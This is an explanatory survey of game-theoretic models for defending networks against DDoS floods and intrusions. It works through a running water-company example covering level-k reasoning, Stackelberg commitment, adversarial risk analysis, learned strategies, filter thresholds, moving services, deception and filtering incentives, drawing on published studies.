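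This guarantee holds only if the botnet floods one target at a time. If it floods D and K together, the loss is 14 with the filter at D and 15 with the filter at K, so randomising no longer helps.

### Thinking a fixed number of steps ahead

People rarely calculate equilibria. Many predict an opponent by reasoning in steps, such as "they will expect me to guard D, so they will flood K." Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed this idea into level-k models in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, for example at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

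If level-0 players choose among the three services with equal probability, the water company's game goes like this:

| Level | Defender guards | Attacker floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | K |
| 3 | K | K |
| 4 | K | D |
| 5 | D | D |

Level 5 repeats level 1, and the cycle continues forever, so reasoning through more levels doesn't bring a player closer to a right answer. A level-4 defender loses 15 against a level-4 attacker, while a level-1 defender loses nothing against a level-1 attacker.

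Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong assume in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004) that players expect their opponents to be a mixture of all lower levels, instead of only the level just below their own. Players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, and an average level of about 1.5 fits many laboratory games. With that average, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

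This stops the cycle, because very high levels are rare and hardly affect anybody's expectations. In the water company's game, attackers flood D at level 1 and K at every higher level. Defenders guard D up to level 3 and K from level 4 onwards. Across all levels, 41% of attackers flood D, 52% flood K and 7% flood P.

A company that faced exactly this population should always guard K. Its average loss would be 6.2, about one unit less than the equilibrium guarantees. But an attacker who notices the pattern can flood D every time and cause a loss of 15.

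Anibal Sanjab and Walid Saad applied the idea to power grids in 2016. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) describes their attackers as having three levels of thinking. The simplest attacker chooses targets at random, the next looks at electrical loads, and the most sophisticated solves the equations that grid operators use to find the best way to run the network. The defender assigns a weight to each type and picks the single defence with the best weighted result. Lanier and Vorobeychik point out that the modeller has to specify each level by hand and that the defence is deterministic. A fixed defence is reasonable against attackers who never learn, but a DDoS attacker can learn where a filter is by sending a short flood.

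### When it helps to be observed

If the attacker can see where the filter is, the company's best choice is to guard D, and it loses 14 units an hour instead of 7.2. Keeping the filter's position secret therefore prevents nearly half of that loss, about 6.8 units an hour.

A defender can still benefit from being observed when attacks are costly, because a visible defence may deter the attacker. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, work out when this happens. In their model, the defender can protect any number of facilities at a cost of *p* each, and protection works perfectly. The attacker either attacks one facility at a cost of *c* or does nothing. The "security effort" on a facility is the probability that the defender protects it.

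Suppose the water company can rent a filter for each service, and a flood costs the attacker 2 units. The portal is then safe, since flooding it causes a loss of only 1. An attacker who floods D expects to gain 15(1 − ρ) − 2, where ρ is the probability that D has a filter. This gain reaches zero at ρ = 13/15, or 87%. The equivalent figure for K is 6/7, or 86%. Announcing these two probabilities deters the attacker completely. (At exactly these values the attacker is indifferent, but a tiny increase would settle the matter.)

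Wu and Amin's formulas give the company's total cost, filters included, at three prices:

| Price per filter | Chance of attack, plan unseen | Cost, plan unseen | Chance of attack, plan announced | Cost, plan announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 6.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 100% | 14.5 | 0 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 14.7 | 100% | 14.7 |

At a price of 3, the company uses the same amount of filtering whether or not it announces it, but the announcement prevents the attacks that would otherwise get through. At 8, heavy filtering is worthwhile only if the attacker can see it. The company would include almost no filtering in an unseen plan, because it could not influence the attacker that way. At 10, deterrence costs more than it saves. The outcome changes at prices of 7.2 and 8.4.

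The benefit of announcing a plan shrinks towards zero as attacks get cheaper. This is a problem for defenders against DDoS attacks, because a client who rents a botnet for a small fee has little to lose from a failed flood. Wu and Amin also limit the attacker to one facility at a time, which fits a bombing better than a DDoS attack, since a botnet can flood several facilities at once.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors in a network and an attacker who chooses routes to valuable targets. The attacker can attack several targets at once. The paper compares three cases: the attacker knows nothing about the defender's choice, sees the exact sensor positions, or knows only the probabilities.

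Their smallest example has two separate routes to two targets, and one perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. If the attacker can see the sensor, the attacker takes the other route, which yields 3 for the attacker and −1 for the defender. If the defender hides the sensor and places it on either route with equal probability, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average. The attacker therefore uses both routes. One intrusion is detected and the other succeeds, so the defender ends up with 0.

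Lin and colleagues also prove that each side can get the same payoff in the simultaneous game as in the game with observed probabilities, for example when the game is zero-sum up to a scale factor. The water company's game with a single filter meets this condition, but Wu and Amin's game doesn't, because what one side spends is not a gain for the other.

Whether the defender has a best strategy can depend on what the attacker does when indifferent between options. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent attacker chooses whatever suits the defender. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an indifferent attacker chooses what is worse for the defender, who then has no best strategy. The water company could face the same problem, because every small reduction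 towards 13/15 saves money but the attack resumes at 13/15 itself.

Cheng and colleagues treat the defender as the side that commits first because real defences are often visible and stay unchanged after deployment, so attackers can study them at length. But finding the best commitment in a repeated game gets much harder as the number of targets grows. As a shortcut, they propose a type of strategy that keeps the two sides' long-run payoffs in a fixed linear relationship whatever the attacker does. They prove that the best possible result of such a strategy equals that of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, although the defender can't reach it in every game.

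### What the attacker believes

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three assumptions about what an intruder already inside a network knows about its defense. The defender protects a fixed number of nodes at random times, and the intruder advances in between. The payoff is the probability that the intruder reaches the target before the defender acts again. The intruder either knows which nodes the defender has protected, knows nothing and treats every deployment as equally likely, or estimates the probability of each deployment from how often the defender has protected each node before.

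In the water company example, the company loses 14 to an attacker with full knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing and gives each filter position a probability of one third will flood D, which gains 10 on average, compared with 9.3 for K. A company that predicts this can guard D and lose nothing.

The third condition gives the defender a way to mislead the attacker. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the probability that the filter is at D, ignoring the portal. The attacker floods K if q is above 15/29, or 52%, and D if it is below. Suppose the attacker starts as if it had already seen the filter once in each place, then sees it at D on three days out of four. Now q is 4/6, or 67%, so the attacker will flood K. If the company moves the filter to K that day, it loses nothing. The attacker adds this sighting and q falls to 57%, so the company can block the flood at K once more. After that,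 q falls to 50% and the attacker switches to D.

Kouam and Rass report that managing an intruder's beliefs in this way reduces the disadvantage of being observed. In their tests on attack graphs of one computer network and two robots, optimised placement also clearly beat simple rules. Their defender never randomises, because they argue that organisations need clear instructions and find random responses hard to carry out. This is a fair practical point, but the lack of randomisation leaves their defender fully exposed when the intruder knows the deployment.

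### Adversarial risk analysis

A company seldom knows an attacker's payoffs or beliefs exactly. Adversarial risk analysis treats them as uncertain quantities and advises only one side, usually the defender. The analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Write down the attacker's decision problem, including the options, costs, gains and chances of success.
2. Replace each unknown number with a probability distribution.
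3. Draw a value from each distribution, work out the attacker's best choice, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an attack comes out best is its predicted probability.
4. Choose the defence with the best expected result against these predictions.

For the water company, the unknown number could be q, the attacker's estimate of the probability that the filter is at D. If the company has no idea what q is, it may treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the attacker floods D is then 15/29, or about 52%, and the company should guard D, with an expected loss of 6.8. But if the company thinks D is the obvious place for a filter, so that q lies between 0.4 and 1, the probability of a flood at D drops to about 20%. The company should then guard K, with an expected loss of 2.9. Both losses are lower than the equilibrium's 7.2, but the company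 can count on them only if it is right about the attacker.

The company could also ask how the attacker arrives at q, but that depends on what the attacker thinks the company expects, and so on without end. In 2012, Casey Rothschild, Laura McLay and Seth Guikema combined adversarial risk analysis with level-k reasoning, which stops this chain after a chosen number of steps. The chain doesn't arise if the attacker sees the defence before acting. Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, concentrate on this case because cyber defences are usually in place before an attack.

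In their introductory example, an attack costs the attacker 100 and earns 200 if it succeeds. Defending the system costs 100, and a successful attack costs the defender 200. Defence reduces the chance of success from 80% to 20%, so the attacker's expected profit falls from 60 to −60 and the attacker stays away. The defender therefore pays 100 to avoid an expected loss of 160.

### How much DDoS protection to buy

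*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the method to a company whose competitor may launch DDoS attacks to win its customers. The company would lose its entire market share, worth €1.5 million, after five to eight days of outage. The competitor gains whatever the company loses, but risks legal and reputational costs if caught. The company can choose among 40 combinations of a fire system, a firewall, staff procedures and cloud-based DDoS protection, and can add insurance.

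In this model, the size of a flood follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 Gbps, and a successful attack lasts four hours on average. A flood succeeds only if it exceeds the capacity of the protection. The distribution implies these chances:

| Protection | Price | Chance that a flood succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% |
| 2 Gbps | €2,400 | 95% |
| 5 Gbps | €3,600 | 44% |
| 10 Gbps | €4,800 | 3% |
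| 1,000 Gbps | €12,000 | practically 0 |

The distribution looks dated, because nearly all floods in Cloudflare's counts are much smaller than 5 Gbps and a few are hundreds of times larger.

Wang and Neil simplify this case and change some of its details. In their model, a company chooses 0, 2, 5, 10 or 100 Gbps of protection. The attacker sees the choice and then decides how many days to attack in a month, from 0 to 30. Each attack costs the attacker £792 and has a 0.2% chance of being detected, which would cost the attacker about £2.4 million. The probability of success also depends on how far the flood exceeds the protection. Wang and Neil recommend 5 Gbps, predict that the attacker will attack on all 30 days, and put the company's loss at £3,605.

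These results are inconsistent. Protection of 5 Gbps costs £3,600, which leaves £5 for the damage from a month of attacks. Since the attacker's gain equals the company's damage, the attacker would spend nearly £24,000 to gain £5. The paper's formulas instead imply about six successful attacks, 25 hours of outage and a loss of roughly £250,000. With 10 Gbps, the attacker would gain only a few hundred pounds per attack on average, less than an attack costs, so the attacker should not attack and the company would pay only £4,800. The example illustrates the method, but companies can't rely on its figures to decide how much protection to buy.

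Another of Wang and Neil's examples models a DDoS contest over a working week. On Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the defender buys 0, 12 or 24 hours of protection a day, and on Tuesday and Thursday, the attacker chooses 0, 12 or 24 hours of flooding. Each choice also applies the next day. Protection and flooding both cost £500 an hour, and an unprotected day of flooding interrupts 100 orders worth £300 each.

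The model recommends 12 hours of protection on Monday and Wednesday and none on Friday, and predicts no attack. The threat of a response probably deters the attacker, even though half of Tuesday is unprotected. A 24-hour flood on Tuesday would gain the attacker £15,000 and cost £12,000, but the defender would respond with full protection on Wednesday, when the attacker would spend another £12,000 and gain nothing.

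The defender can correct the prediction as the week goes on. If the attacker floods the service for 24 hours on Tuesday after all, the model recommends full protection on Wednesday. If the attacker then floods it for 12 hours on Thursday, the recommendation for Friday rises from 0 to 12 hours. If the defender learns only whether an attack succeeded, and not how long it lasted, a failed attack on Tuesday leaves Wednesday's protection at 12 hours, and a successful one on Thursday raises Friday's to 24. The model doesn't use Tuesday's unexpected attack to revise its estimate of the attacker's costs, so it still predicts no attack on Thursday. A real defender would probably conclude that flooding costs the attacker less than assumed.

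Wang and Neil calculate the exact best choices when there are few options. For larger problems, *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) uses a more efficient form of random simulation. It also covers contests in which both sides move at the same time, though its case study is about disinformation.

### Misjudged probabilities

All of these calculations assume that a defender who has a probability will use it correctly. Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, model defenders who don't. They use a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, in which a true probability p feels like

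w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

At α = 1, people perceive probabilities correctly. At α = 0.5, a 1% chance feels like 12% and a 90% chance like 72%. The water company gains from filtering its name server early once the chance of an attack is above 45%, but at α = 0.5 it would wait until the chance reached 53%.

To test for these errors, Abdallah and colleagues paid 145 students to defend two small attack graphs. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 24 units of defence among the edges, then learned whether the attack had succeeded. In the first graph, every attack had to cross one critical edge, and only 27% of students invested as an unbiased defender would. In the second, one edge was not worth defending, however a student perceived the probabilities, but only 29% left it undefended. The rest spread their budget over every edge, as many people do with investments.

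Ten rounds of feedback helped only slightly. Abdallah and colleagues argue that experts would make similar mistakes, citing a review in which 9 of 13 comparisons found no difference between students and professionals. However, those professionals weren't necessarily defending networks, and security staff have colleagues and software to check their decisions.

The students played only defenders, so the experiment doesn't show how human attackers choose. Abdallah and colleagues' standard attacker always finds the most vulnerable path to each target. If real attackers also misjudge probabilities, or return to targets they know, a defence built for the standard attacker would protect some services too heavily.

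### Predictions learned by training

When a game has too many strategies to list, a program can learn to predict its opponent by playing against it repeatedly. Lanier and Vorobeychik use this method to model Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US agencies attribute to China and that has compromised American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. Their model covers stealthy intrusion rather than DDoS flooding. The attacker gains from each device it compromises, and the defender gains from the work its computers complete.

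The method, known as double oracle, builds up a list of strategies for each side:

1. Start with one or a few simple strategies for each player.
2. Play every pair against each other in the simulator and find the equilibrium of the resulting table.
3. Train a new strategy for each player against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the table and repeat until neither side improves much.

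This doesn't cycle as level-k reasoning does, because earlier strategies stay in the table and each new one has to work against a mixture instead of only the opponent's latest move. In the water company's game, suppose the lists contain only "guard D" and "flood D". The attacker's best response is to flood K, and once this is on the list, the defender's best response is to guard K. The table now has two strategies for each side, and its equilibrium is the mixture with probabilities 15/29 and 14/29. Neither side gains by adding the portal, so the process stops.

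Lanier and Vorobeychik use reinforcement learning for the third step, so the programs learn from rewards in simulated games. A player can act on any combination of devices at once, which makes the number of possible actions very large. Their program therefore scores the actions for each device separately, keeps the most promising ones, picks one for each device and merges the picks. This method finds a better response, but not always the best one. They acknowledge that it can miss attacks that benefit the attacker only when two devices are hit together.

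The simulated network starts with ten devices and runs for 30 steps. The attacker controls 40% of the active computers at the start. The attacker can probe for new devices or exploit vulnerabilities. The defender can scan for unusual activity, clean or upgrade devices, block connections, or restore an earlier state, which loses work. The defender doesn't see which devices are compromised.

In one version, the attacker also has a private zero-day exploit. Both players know the range of exploits it could be, but only the attacker knows which one it is. The defender therefore trains for the best average result over the whole range. Its average payoffs in this version were:

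| Defence | Against the trained attacker | Against a random attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | −32 | −24 |
| Random actions | −73 | −62 |
| None | −108 | −68 |
| Fixed schedule | −1,500 | −1,471 |

The fixed schedule scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30. Its very poor score has little to do with prediction, because it scored −1,486 even when nobody attacked. The payoffs in this version penalise the schedule's scans and resets heavily. A fairer comparison is with no defence. Against the trained attacker, training reduced the loss by 70% relative to that baseline.

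The trained attacker earned more than the other attackers against the trained defender, 612 compared with 468 for random attacks. But against a defender who acted at random, random attacks earned more, 712 compared with 645. Without the private exploit, random attacks also earned more against the fixed schedule, 1,044 compared with 840. A program that has learned to predict a skilled opponent may therefore do worse against an unskilled one than a program that acts at random. Lanier and Vorobeychik take the results as confirmation that the trained pair is close to an equilibrium. But testing the pair against a handful of simple alternatives can't establish this, because a strategy that neither program discovered might still beat them.

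In their simulations, the defender also scanned less often as the value of completed work rose from 0.1 to 10 per task, because scanning interrupts work. Raising the cost of defence had the same effect, and in extreme cases the defender stopped defending. An attacker who expected such a company to be equally vigilant at all times would be wrong during its busiest periods.

Lanier and Vorobeychik estimated the value of the attacker's secret by telling the defender which extra exploit to expect. The defender always did better with this information, and the benefit was greatest when there were few possible exploits.

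## Games of flooding and filtering

So far, the water company's filter has stopped every flood and let every customer through. Real filters miss some attack traffic and turn away some customers, and games built for DDoS attacks assign a penalty to both errors. The attacker in these games decides how many machines to use and how fast each one sends traffic. The defender decides how strictly to filter, how much capacity to buy and where in the network to put it.

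### Strict and loose filters

Suppose the company's customer portal has a 100 megabit-per-second (Mbps) link. Ninety households send 0.2 Mbps each, and ten businesses, which upload meter readings in bulk, send 2 Mbps each. The filter blocks any source that sends faster than a threshold. A loose threshold of 2 Mbps lets every customer through, while a strict threshold of 0.2 Mbps blocks the ten businesses.

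The attacker can get past the filter by having each machine send exactly at the threshold. With the loose filter, 31 machines fill the link, because 38 + 31 × 2 = 100. With the strict filter, the attacker needs 410, because 18 + 410 × 0.2 = 100. The strict filter forces the attacker to use 13 times as many machines, but with it the company loses ten customers even when nobody attacks.

To turn this into payoffs, suppose the attacker gains 1 unit for each customer the flood shuts out and pays 0.1 for each machine. If the link drops packets regardless of who sent them, a flood by m machines (more than 31) against the loose filter earns the attacker

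100 × (1 − 100/(38 + 2m)) − 0.1m.

When the attacker uses 200 machines, the link receives 438 Mbps and can deliver 23% of it. The company loses the equivalent of 77 customers, and the attacker's payoff is 77 − 20 = 57. Another hundred machines would shut out only seven more customers and cost ten units. Against the strict filter, no flood gives the attacker a positive payoff. For example, 580 machines would shut out 23 households and cost 58 units.

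If the attacker's only options are this flood and no attack, the company loses this many customers:

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 10 |
| Flood by 200 machines | 77 | 10 |

Neither side can stick to one choice, because the attacker floods if the filter is loose but not if it is strict, and without a flood the company prefers the loose filter. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the attacker floods the portal with probability 10/77, or 13%, and the company uses the loose filter with probability 20/77, or 26%. The company loses ten customers on average, which is no better than filtering strictly all the time.

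These results depend heavily on the price of a machine, which the company can only guess. At half the price, the attacker's best flood shuts out 43 households and costs 43, so the strict filter barely deters the attacker. An attacker who already controls a botnet may pay almost nothing per attack, and the filter would not deter them. An adversarial risk analysis would replace the single price with a range.

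An attacker can also find a sharp threshold easily by trial and error. The company could instead drop each source's packets with a probability that rises gradually with the source's sending rate x in Mbps, such as 1/(1 + e^(−5(x − 1))). Under this rule, households lose under 2% of their packets and the businesses lose over 99%. A machine that sends at 2 Mbps gets almost nothing through. The attacker gets the most traffic through by sending about 0.8 Mbps per machine, of which 0.58 Mbps arrives, and needs about 140 machines to fill the link.

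### The 2010 bandwidth game

In *On modeling and simulation of game theory-based defense mechanisms*, Wu, Shiva and colleagues (2010) modeled attacks that exhaust bandwidth as a game between an attacker and a defender. They covered attacks from a single machine and from many, each as both a static and a dynamic game. The defender looks for the firewall settings that block attack traffic and let legitimate traffic through, while the attacker looks for the most effective sending rate or botnet size. The researchers recommend the defender's settings at the Nash equilibrium and tested them in NS-3, a program that simulates networks packet by packet.

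A dynamic game can give a different answer, as the portal example shows. Suppose the company normally uses the loose filter and can switch to the strict one within a minute of a flood starting. In an hour-long flood it loses 77 customers for one minute and 10 for the other 59, or 11 on average, and it loses nobody when there is no attack. Switching therefore loses fewer customers on average than a permanently strict filter, unless floods are under way more than 90% of the time. It also deters the attacker, who would spend 20 units to cause very little damage.

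Like the portal example, the 2010 game is non-zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy gives the defender a weaker guarantee than in a zero-sum game. In the zero-sum game with one filter and several services, the company's mixed strategy capped its average loss whatever the attacker did. In the portal example, the company's 26% depends on the attacker's costs. If an attacker with free machines floods the portal every time, the company loses 27 customers on average instead of ten. A cautious company would do better to filter strictly all the time and lose ten customers for certain.

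Two later papers by members of the same group made the tests more realistic. Bedi, Roy and Shiva (2011), in *Game theory-based defense mechanisms against DDoS attacks on TCP/TCP-friendly flows*, extended the game to traffic that slows down when packets are lost, as most internet traffic does. Bedi, Shiva and Roy (2014), in *A game inspired defense mechanism against distributed denial of service attacks*, combined the game with real intrusion-detection and firewall software on DeterLab, a public testbed, and called the results promising. Such a test can show whether a real firewall can apply the recommended settings in time, but not whether real attackers choose their rates as the equilibrium predicts.

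### Quick detection, precise blocking

A defender who tightens the filter only during an attack has to detect the attack first, and quick detection risks false alarms. *EdgePoW* (2026) measures this trade-off for floods of connection requests, at about 350,000 packets a second:

| Detection threshold | Detection time setting | False positives | Attack packets let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 second | 4.8% | 420,000 |
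| 2 | 1 second | 1.6% | 385,000 |
| 5 | 1 second | 0.0% | 350,000 |
| 2 | 3 seconds | 0.3% | 1,120,000 |

At a threshold of 2, waiting three seconds instead of one cuts false positives by about four-fifths but lets through nearly three times as many attack packets. The highest threshold tested produced the fewest false positives and also let through the fewest attack packets, probably because this attack was far above every threshold tested. An attacker who knew the threshold would send just below it, which would make a very high threshold a serious weakness.

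Once *EdgePoW*'s defence detects a flood, it makes each client solve a harder computational puzzle before connecting. The puzzle takes about 65,000 calculations, which a desktop computer can do in 0.3 milliseconds. A small connected device that manages 100,000 calculations a second needs about two-thirds of a second. This would limit each camera in a botnet to one or two connections a second, but it also slows any of the water company's sensors that use similar chips.

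*Strategic Resource Management Decisions in Computer Networks* (Fouquet, 2011) analyses a defence in which relay servers redirect each request n times before passing it to the protected web server. An attacker therefore has to send n + 1 requests for each one that arrives, so with three redirects only a quarter of the flood gets through. But the attacker can reuse the last message in the chain until it expires. If the attacker can send N requests in that time, Fouquet's upper bound implies that up to N/(N + n) of the flood arrives. For N = 1,000 and n = 3 that is 99.7%, so an expiry time gives very little protection by itself.

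Suppose a filter blocks traffic by address, and 40 attacking machines share an address block with ten customers. A single rule covering the whole block would stop all 40 machines but also shut out the customers. Using 40 separate rules would spare the customers but take up more space in the filter. *Adaptive Distributed Filtering of DDoS Traffic on the Internet* (2023) treats this as a trade-off between the attack traffic covered, the legitimate traffic lost and the number of rules. If the attacker forges a customer's address, blocking that address anywhere on the route they share also shuts out the customer. Placing the filter where only attack traffic passes avoids this, so a filter's location can matter as much as its threshold.

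### An attacker who knows the network

Fouquet also studies how a defender should divide capacity among services. His model is based on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders each divide their troops among several battlefields. In the DDoS version, the defender first divides capacity among servers, and the attacker sees this division before dividing the flood. The attacker's payoff is the share of legitimate packets lost.

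Each extra unit of attack traffic on an overloaded service does less damage than the one before. A weak attacker therefore concentrates on one target, while a stronger attacker spreads its traffic over several. In one of Fouquet's simulated networks, with randomly generated dependencies, the attacker needs about 500 units of traffic per round to do any damage. It adds a second target at 1,550 units, a third at 2,600 and a fourth at 2,950.

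Bottlenecks can override this pattern. Another of the networks belongs to a company with a name server and a web server behind a single router, and three more web servers outside it. A flood of just over 500 units begins to overload the weakest outside server, which has a capacity of 600 and already handles 100 units of legitimate requests. At 900 units or more, the attacker does better by sending everything through the router. Whether the packets are addressed to the name server or the web server behind it doesn't matter, because the router fails first.

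Fouquet then searched for the best defence, giving the defender 70,000 units of capacity and the attacker 20,000. The program tested 642 defences, searching for the most damaging attack against each, and kept those that still served the most legitimate requests. The best it found scored 3,074, but one that Fouquet designed by hand scored 4,690, 53% more. On a smaller network with three public services, the hand-designed defence scored less than 1% higher than the program's best.

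Searches of this kind took four to six hours, while searching only for the best attack usually took less than a minute. Fouquet suggests that an operator could use the program to find the weak spots and then fix them by hand.

### Moving services during an attack

If the defender's layout is fixed, the attacker can take as long as it needs to find weak spots. Data centres can now move a running service from one physical machine to another, so the defender can change the layout during an attack. The attacker notices that something has changed but doesn't see where each service has gone, so it has to find out by trying different floods.

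Fouquet first measured how moving a server affects the number of requests it answers. Over 60 seconds, a small web server answered 1,034 requests when it stayed in place and 1,018 when it moved. A server with twenty times as much memory answered only 909 when it moved. Each move interrupted service for less than a second. In another test, two overloaded services sharing one machine answered 1,017 requests between them. When the defence detected the overload and moved one to an idle machine, they answered 1,833.

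The simulation has five services on three machines, with capacities of 200, 100 and 100. Every 200 rounds, the defender decides whether to move any services. Fouquet compares three defenders:

- **The static defender** keeps the best fixed layout.
- **The bin-packing defender** looks at the current load on each service and finds a layout that would carry it, with few moves.
- **The anticipating defender** tries every layout and chooses mainly according to how much damage the attacker's best response to it would do. This counts for 80% of the score, and the current attack and the cost of moving make up the rest.

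There are four attackers. The static attacker searches once for a good flood and keeps using it, the random attacker keeps changing targets at random, and the heuristic attacker searches again whenever it detects a change. The "cheating" attacker searches for as long as the heuristic one, but then learns the true layout and sends the best possible flood.

Bin-packing worked very well against the static attacker but barely helped against the heuristic and cheating ones. When the attacker had between 180 and 280 units, it did worse than leaving everything in place, because each move carried a penalty. The random attacker did badly against the static defender but much better against bin-packing, which kept making moves to prepare for a flood that was already over. The anticipating defender avoided these useless moves and did somewhat better than bin-packing against the cleverer attackers, but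 it did worse against the static attacker because it gave up some immediate protection to be less vulnerable later.

The gain from anticipation was small, and it is hard to obtain on a larger network because the number of possible layouts rises from 243 with three machines and five services to about 60 million with six machines and ten services. Fouquet's warning against basing decisions on what the attacker has just done may be more useful, because an attacker who can influence the defender's data can steer the defender's next move.

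### Luring the attacker with a false weakness

Thakoor, Vayanos and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory for Strategic DDoS Mitigation*, use the attacker's observations as bait. Their defender is an internet provider that has to divide its computing capacity among filters for different types of attack. If the provider can handle f_a units of type a and the attacker sends g_a, the attacker's payoff is

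Σ u_a × max(g_a − f_a, 0),

where u_a is the damage from each unit that gets through. Both sides have a fixed budget, and the provider loses whatever the attacker gains.

If the provider's allocation never changes, the attacker does best to put the whole budget into one type. The provider's best fixed allocation therefore makes every type equally rewarding to attack. With three equal types and 30 units on each side, the provider assigns 10 units to each type, the attacker sends 30 of one type, and 20 get through. The provider would need 90 units to block every possible attack.

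In the paper's example, the game lasts two rounds, and the attacker begins with ten units of each type. A provider that divides its capacity evenly loses nothing in the first round and 20 in the second, when the attacker picks one type. A deceptive provider leaves one type poorly protected in the first round, and six units get through. In the second round, the attacker sends all 30 units of that type, but the provider has assigned its whole capacity to that type and blocks them all, so its total loss is 6, compared with 20 for the even allocation.

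The attacker's first move in this example is weak, because an even allocation can absorb exactly ten units of each type. An attacker who put everything into one type at random would get 20 units through on average in the first round against either provider. The totals would then be 40 without deception and 20 with it, so deception still helps. But it leaves the provider worse off if the attacker anticipates it. By attacking one of the types that the provider leaves unprotected in the second round, the attacker gets all 30 units through, for a total of 36 in the original example.

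In the general model, the attacker predicts the provider's next allocation as a weighted average of an even split and the last few allocations. The provider has to know these weights exactly, and Thakoor and colleagues leave uncertainty about them to future work. They also suggest limiting how much an attacker can send without being detected.

Computing the best plan took 48 minutes for five attack types and five rounds, and most cases with ten rounds and four or five types exceeded the one-hour limit. Faster methods came within about 10% of the best result in several cases. One, which repeats a sequence of two allocations, always beat the best fixed allocation. A separate calculation, which assigns the filtering software to servers to keep delays low, took 55 minutes for 100 servers. Most floods end sooner, so a provider would have to prepare its plans in advance.

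### Flooded links, reflectors and connected devices

An attacker can cut off a service without sending it any packets. In a link-flooding attack, machines send traffic across a few links that the target's connection depends on. *On Modeling Link Flooding Attacks and Defenses* describes how the network behind those links gradually loses its connection. A filter at a water company targeted this way would receive no attack traffic to block, but fewer customers would be able to reach the company's service.

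The defender's main choice is then how to route traffic. Suppose the company sends 4 units of traffic and can use two links with a capacity of 10 each, and the attacker can send 20 units. If the company uses one link and the attacker floods it, 42% of the company's traffic arrives. If the company picks a link at random and the attacker has to guess which one, 71% arrives on average. If the company splits its traffic evenly, at least 73% arrives, even if the attacker knows about the split.

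*HYDRA* (2026) simulates link flooding on networks of satellites in low Earth orbit and compares three routing defences with the usual shortest-path routing. All three reduced the attack's success, but spreading traffic over several routes helped less than choosing routes at random or avoiding heavily used links. If two routes share a link, splitting traffic between them gives less protection than in the example. *HYDRA* tests attacks against fixed defences, so its attacker and defender don't respond to each other as players in a game would.

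Link flooding can also start from traffic that looks harmless. In *Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks*, Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues treat it as a signalling game, in which one player has to infer hidden information from the other's action. They consider a moving-target defence, which keeps changing the network.

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends forged queries to other people's servers, which send their replies to the victim. The replies can be much larger than the queries. Suppose they are ten times as large, and the water company's portal has the strict filter. Filling the link takes 82 Mbps of replies from at least 410 reflecting servers, but only 8.2 Mbps of queries, which five machines can send at 2 Mbps each. The threshold still limits each source, but the attacker can use the reflecting servers at almost no cost.

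Kengne Tchendji, Velempini and Chassem Kamdem (2025), in *Multi-objective game for fighting against Distributed Reflection DoS attacks in software-defined network*, use Nash equilibrium to predict the defender's best moves against these attacks. They argue that most existing countermeasures ignore how the attacker behaves over time, and that limiting the botnet's growth could greatly reduce the damage. This gives the defender an option missing from the games above, which take the attacker's machines as given.

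In *Triarchy-Based for DDoS-Resilient IoT Networks*, Javadpour, Ja'fari and colleagues (2026) look for the most cost-efficient attack paths through large networks of connected devices, because protecting even some of the devices can make the whole network much more resilient. They prove that finding such a path is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large network. Their defence uses reinforcement learning to decide what to change in the network and when.

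### Who pays to filter near the source

Filtering is easiest close to the attacking machines. If 1,000 machines in 100 networks each send 2 Mbps, the victim's link receives 2,000 Mbps, but each of those networks would have to block only 20 Mbps. However, they would be filtering at their own expense to protect a stranger. *FAIR* (2015) calls it unrealistic to assume that competing providers will devote filtering capacity to distant victims. According to *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019), operators have rarely cooperated on such filtering, and almost all filtering now takes place on behalf of the networks that serve the targets.

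*Active Internet Traffic Filtering* changes the incentive by punishing providers that refuse to filter. A victim's request to block traffic goes to the network closest to the attacker. If that network ignores the request, the job of blocking falls to its own provider, which can disconnect it. Providers would then have a reason to stop forged traffic from leaving their networks, since they would receive fewer requests later. The threat works only if the network's provider is willing to lose a paying customer to protect a victim who pays it nothing.

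Competition for customers may be a stronger incentive. In *A Game Theoretical Analysis of Distributed Denial-of-Service Defense Incentive*, Zhang, Li and colleagues model providers that charge customers for the traffic they deliver. A provider that filters attack traffic loses the income from delivering it, but can charge a lower rate for filtering it and win customers from its rivals. If the provider's bill is x lower than a rival's, a customer chooses that provider with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), where a higher λ means that customers judge the bills more accurately.

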